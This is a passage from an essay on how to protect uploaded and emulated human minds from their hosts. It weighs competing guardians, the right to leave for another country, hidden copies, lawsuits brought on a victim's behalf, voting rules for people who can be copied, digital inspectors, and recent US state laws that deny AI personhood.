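This only works if the customers have money. A worker who has £2 an hour left after paying for her computer, as in the earlier example, can't afford protection that costs £3. The damaged early versions of an emulation earn nothing, and neither does a researcher's test subject. The brother isn't paid in money, since the firm runs him in return for his work. Somebody else would have to pay to protect these people, and an agency would then have to please whoever was paying.

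Competition also normally works because unhappy customers leave. But an agency that hosts its customers has an operator's powers over them. It could rewind a customer to the day before she decided to leave, or edit her to make her fond of the agency. Either might be cheaper than treating her well, and she would then appear in the agency's figures as a loyal client.

It would be safer for one firm to host the upload and a separate agency to inspect the machine and sue on her behalf, but the two could still collude. If she pays the agency £1,000 a year and the host could make an extra £5,000 by overworking her, a bribe of £2,000 would leave both firms better off. A rival agency could win customers by exposing the deal, but only if the host lets the rival's inspectors in and passes their findings on to the uploads.

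Someone also has to make the host cooperate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that private protection agencies in one territory would fight or make agreements until one agency or a federation of agencies dominated it. Customers want the agency that wins disputes, so the strongest tends to grow. If he was right, competing guardians would turn into something like a state, and simulated people would again have one protector. Agencies operating under an existing state's courts avoid this, but they rely on the kind of public enforcement that Chomanski distrusts.

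### A choice of country

Chomanski also suggests letting simulated people choose their citizenship and switch to countries that offer better conditions. Countries competing for their taxes would then have a reason to treat them well, even without kindness.

Merchant shipping shows how such competition can go wrong. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country they have no other connection with, and critics have long complained that this rewards countries for lax labour rules. Countries compete to please owners, and the crew have little say. If operators choose where to put their computers, countries will compete for operators in the same way. To prevent this, the simulated person has to choose the country and be able to change it later without the operator's consent.

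That requires her host to send her file when she asks. If the file is 0.4 petabytes, as estimated earlier, sending it at ten gigabits a second takes almost four days, and she would have to be paused for at least the final part because her brain changes while she thinks. A host that charged for the line, or kept finding faults in it, could make moving so expensive or slow that she put up with a good deal of mistreatment.

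### Leaving a copy behind

Unlike a person who leaves a country, an upload moves by being copied, so her old host is supposed to delete its own version afterwards. If the host secretly runs nine copies instead, ten women remember deciding to leave, but nine of them are still under its control.

The woman who escaped can't check whether other copies of her exist. A host can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents, but it can't prove that it has kept no copy, because it could send the same deletion receipt after hiding one. An inspector can test a particular disk by filling it with random data and asking for all of that data back. If the disk has no spare room, the host can return everything from it only if the person stored there has been overwritten. But this tests only the disks that the inspector knows about.

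European data-protection law faces a smaller version of this problem. People can require a company to erase their personal data but usually cannot check that it has done so, and regulators rely on audits and large fines. The same approach might deter hosts if the penalty is big enough. Suppose a hidden copy of an upload would earn her old host £100,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will discover it. The penalty then has to exceed £2 million to deter the host. A host could deposit that sum with a court when she moves in, and lose it if anyone ever found a hidden copy. Former employees would be most likely to report one, and a share of the deposit would encourage them to do so.

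Owning the hardware also helps here, because she can have the machine switched off and driven to another building without anyone copying her. The host may already have copied her, though. Homomorphic encryption could stop the host from reading any copies left behind, but not from running them.

Exit therefore works well for taking her labour and money elsewhere, which is what pressures a business to treat her well, but it works much less well for escaping someone who wants to keep her.

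### Suing for those who can't leave

An emulated dog or a badly damaged human emulation can't compare agencies or apply for citizenship. For emulated animals, Chomanski proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Operators would fear the lawsuits, and the share of damages would give strangers a reason to look for victims.

The US False Claims Act already rewards private citizens who sue over fraud against the government, usually with 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Courts have been less willing to hear cases for victims who aren't human. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled that an elephant named Happy couldn't use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment, to leave the Bronx Zoo. A legislature would probably have to create the right to sue on behalf of uploaded or simulated minds.

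Chomanski notes that the plaintiffs have a perverse incentive, because they make money only if somebody has abused an emulation. They might ignore abuse until the damages had grown, or arrange it themselves. He suggests that operators' liability insurers would help control this. An insurer pays less in damages when there is less abuse, so it has a reason to inspect. But it saves just as much when victims go undiscovered, so it shouldn't be the only inspector.

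### The public as a check

Republicans, who object to unchecked power even when nobody abuses it, want citizens to be able to challenge what officials do. An official who decides how to protect simulated people would therefore have to answer to the public. Chomanski doesn't dismiss this, but he doubts that real voters would make such challenges. Investigating how an emulation is treated is difficult, challenging a policy takes time, and most voters know very little even about policies that affect their own lives. He cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that this ignorance is rational. Voters rarely gain anything by studying the issues, because one vote almost never decides an election.

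A customer, by contrast, decides which agency she gets, so she has a good reason to study the options. This is an advantage of Chomanski's scheme, but a smaller one when everything she reads about the agencies comes through her host.

Public challenge doesn't depend on most voters being well informed. A journalist, a charity or a persistent relative can bring a case to court, and a judge has to consider it even if the public isn't interested. Campaigners won some legal protection for animals, as described above, even though animals can't vote or complain, but they didn't win it where it would have cost farmers or laboratories the most.

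The republican answer is strongest if simulated people are citizens themselves. They would be voters who care a great deal about how operators behave, and they could tell other voters about it, as long as an outside official guaranteed their access to the ballot and the press. But someone could then create a million new voters in an afternoon, a problem existing democracies have never had.

### Votes and incomes for people who can be copied

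In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) examine what happens to equal treatment when minds are cheap to copy. Suppose a country of a million people pays each of them £10,000 a year. Somebody then creates nine million digital people with an equal claim. The same budget now gives everyone £1,000, which might be plenty for a digital person on a cheap computer but would leave a human starving. Paying according to need wouldn't protect the humans either, because the money that feeds a human for a day might run a digital person for a year.

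The same nine million could outvote everyone else and change the law on property. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could reproduce this quickly, by pouring garden waste into a machine that produced a baby every few minutes. We would probably limit it, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support each child or to obtain a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, the person who made the copies might have to share one vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom think such rules could be fair to digital people if we would accept them for ourselves.

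A bond is a good protection against careless creators, since an operator would have to set aside money for a person's upkeep before starting them. But splitting one vote among a person's copies would let outsiders dilute it. If a gang stole an uploaded woman's file and made 99 copies, her vote would count for a hundredth of what it did. The rule would have to count only copies she had agreed to, and an operator who can rewind her can usually get her agreement. Live Science quotes Sandberg asking whether inactive backups should have a share of the original's property. If inactive files have no rights, an operator could take away someone's vote by pausing her on election day.

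The forum post *3. Uploading* argues that an upload inherits the vote and human rights of the biological original, and that all the copies must divide one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth between them. This would remove any reason to make copies for political gain. Dividing the vote seems reasonable, but each copy would still feel pain in full. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If that is right, each of two hundred copies of a surgeon needs its own protection against torture, even if they all share a single vote.

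Bostrom and Shulman accept that equal moral status may be compatible with different legal treatment. They suggest that copies from illegal mass duplication might have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. This would disadvantage the copies, who did nothing wrong. That may be tolerable for voting, since otherwise whoever made the copies could use them to decide an election, but deterring duplication would be a poor reason to deny the copies a lawyer.

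Shulman and Bostrom's general principles forbid giving one mind lower status than another because of its material or origin if the two work the same way and have the same experiences. They admit that very unusual minds may call for different treatment, but say that whole brain emulations are too similar to our minds for this exception to apply.

### Inspectors with access to every computer

Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could create, imprison or kill a digital person entirely inside a private computer. They think society may need something like child protection services for digital minds, and that it must be able to monitor any hardware that could run one. They would treat copying such a mind without permission as comparable to kidnapping.

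This gives the inspector more power than any official in Chomanski's review. To limit that power, they suggest using digital inspectors who report whether a crime is under way and then forget what they saw, an idea Shulman had earlier proposed for arms control. Anyone could read the inspector's source code. If two sides distrust each other, the less sophisticated side could design the inspector and the more sophisticated side could check it, because a more sophisticated designer could hide something the other side can't find. For uploads and their host, the uploads' advocates would write the program and the host would check it, but the advocates may lack the skill to write a good enough one.

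Public code doesn't show which program is running, though, so these inspectors would depend on the same kind of trusted hardware as the people they protect. Whoever decides what counts as a crime could also have the inspectors report dissidents. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that digital enforcers could serve tyranny as faithfully as minority rights.

They also want protection against harmful edits to a person's mind. One suggestion is to let an earlier saved state of the person see what an edit did, and approve or veto it. This is a good use of rewinding because nobody has yet altered the earlier version's mind. But the operator should not choose the saved state, because it could try several until one approved. It is also unclear whether an earlier version should have this authority. A woman of sixty, for example, might reasonably refuse to let her twenty-year-old self decide whether she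 had changed for the worse.

They propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI can give it, but they don't think consent is enough. Employers would want more copies of an unusually compliant person, so he could copy himself into an enormous underclass. A minimum standard of treatment that no one can waive would protect his copies better than asking each of them for consent.

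One of their suggestions would make Chomanski's scheme harder to run. They think the law might have to restrict an individual AI's freedom to sell the valuable intellectual property it embodies, or nobody would invest in training such minds. A hospital may not pay for fifteen years of an AI surgeon's education if she can take it to a rival the next day. But if she can't use her skills elsewhere, she has little to offer another host. Human employees keep their own brains even when they lose the same dispute with employers over non-compete clauses.

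### Laws that say software isn't a person

Bostrom and Shulman considered it premature to call for government regulation of digital minds, but several American states have since legislated against recognising them, though without uploads in mind. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with laws or bills that deny AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed the first in 2022. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's 2024 law adds land, plants and the weather.

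Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. It excludes artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors say they were worried about chatbots standing for election, AI chief executives and people who become dangerously attached to AI companions. One sponsor wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life".

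On a plain reading, the law covers an emulated human, since an emulation is a software program running on computer hardware. Her lawyer could argue that she is a person who uses software, as other people use neurons, and that a human being is not a brain. The argument is philosophically respectable, but a court might not accept it, because the legislature listed the program, the hardware and the machine. The original draft would hardly have helped her more. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, it defined a natural person as an individual living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, before the Senate replaced that definition with the present list.

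The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes even closer to describing an upload. The bill defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods. It would declare all such systems nonsentient for every purpose of state law. They couldn't marry, run a company or own property, and anything associated with one would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. Its "owner" would be anyone who creates, controls or operates it. Owners would have to keep proper control over systems that could affect people's welfare or property.

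Sandberg proposed that the emulated person should own the machine. Under the Ohio bill, the operator would own the machine and the person's earnings, and would have a legal duty to stay in control. The bill expressly excludes AI systems from its definition of a person, though the definition includes natural persons, and a lawyer might argue that an emulation has cognitive functions instead of simulating them. The bill was still in committee in the Ohio House of Representatives in April 2026.

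The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* contains very similar provisions. The Oklahoma House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) is from 21 April, when the bill was still waiting for further debate.

These legislators reasonably worry that a company might try to escape liability for an accident by blaming its software. Likewise, a host that can edit its uploaded bookkeeper shouldn't be able to blame him for false accounts. But a law can hold the host liable without declaring that the bookkeeper feels nothing.

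In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, points out that none of the laws or bills expires or requires a scientific review. He suggests that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. For emulations, a legislature could add an exception now, while it affects nobody. The courts may also intervene. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law for interfering with the powers of judges, and a state's definition of a person doesn't determine who counts as one under the federal Constitution.

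Private remedies such as competing guardians also depend on a state first recognising uploads as persons. Without that recognition, an upload can't sign a contract with a protection agency, own the wages to pay for it or sue if it cheats her. She may also lose what she owned before the scan. Most American states treat someone as dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, so if scanning destroys her brain, her property could pass to her heirs before the upload wakes up.

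She could prepare for this by leaving the hardware and some money in a trust. American law already lets people do this for a pet, which can't own anything either, and the owner or a court can appoint someone to make sure the trustees spend the money on the animal. Whether courts would accept a trust for an upload is uncertain. If they did, her safety would depend on her trustees, so she should choose people who don't work for the host and have someone independent of the trustees monitor them.
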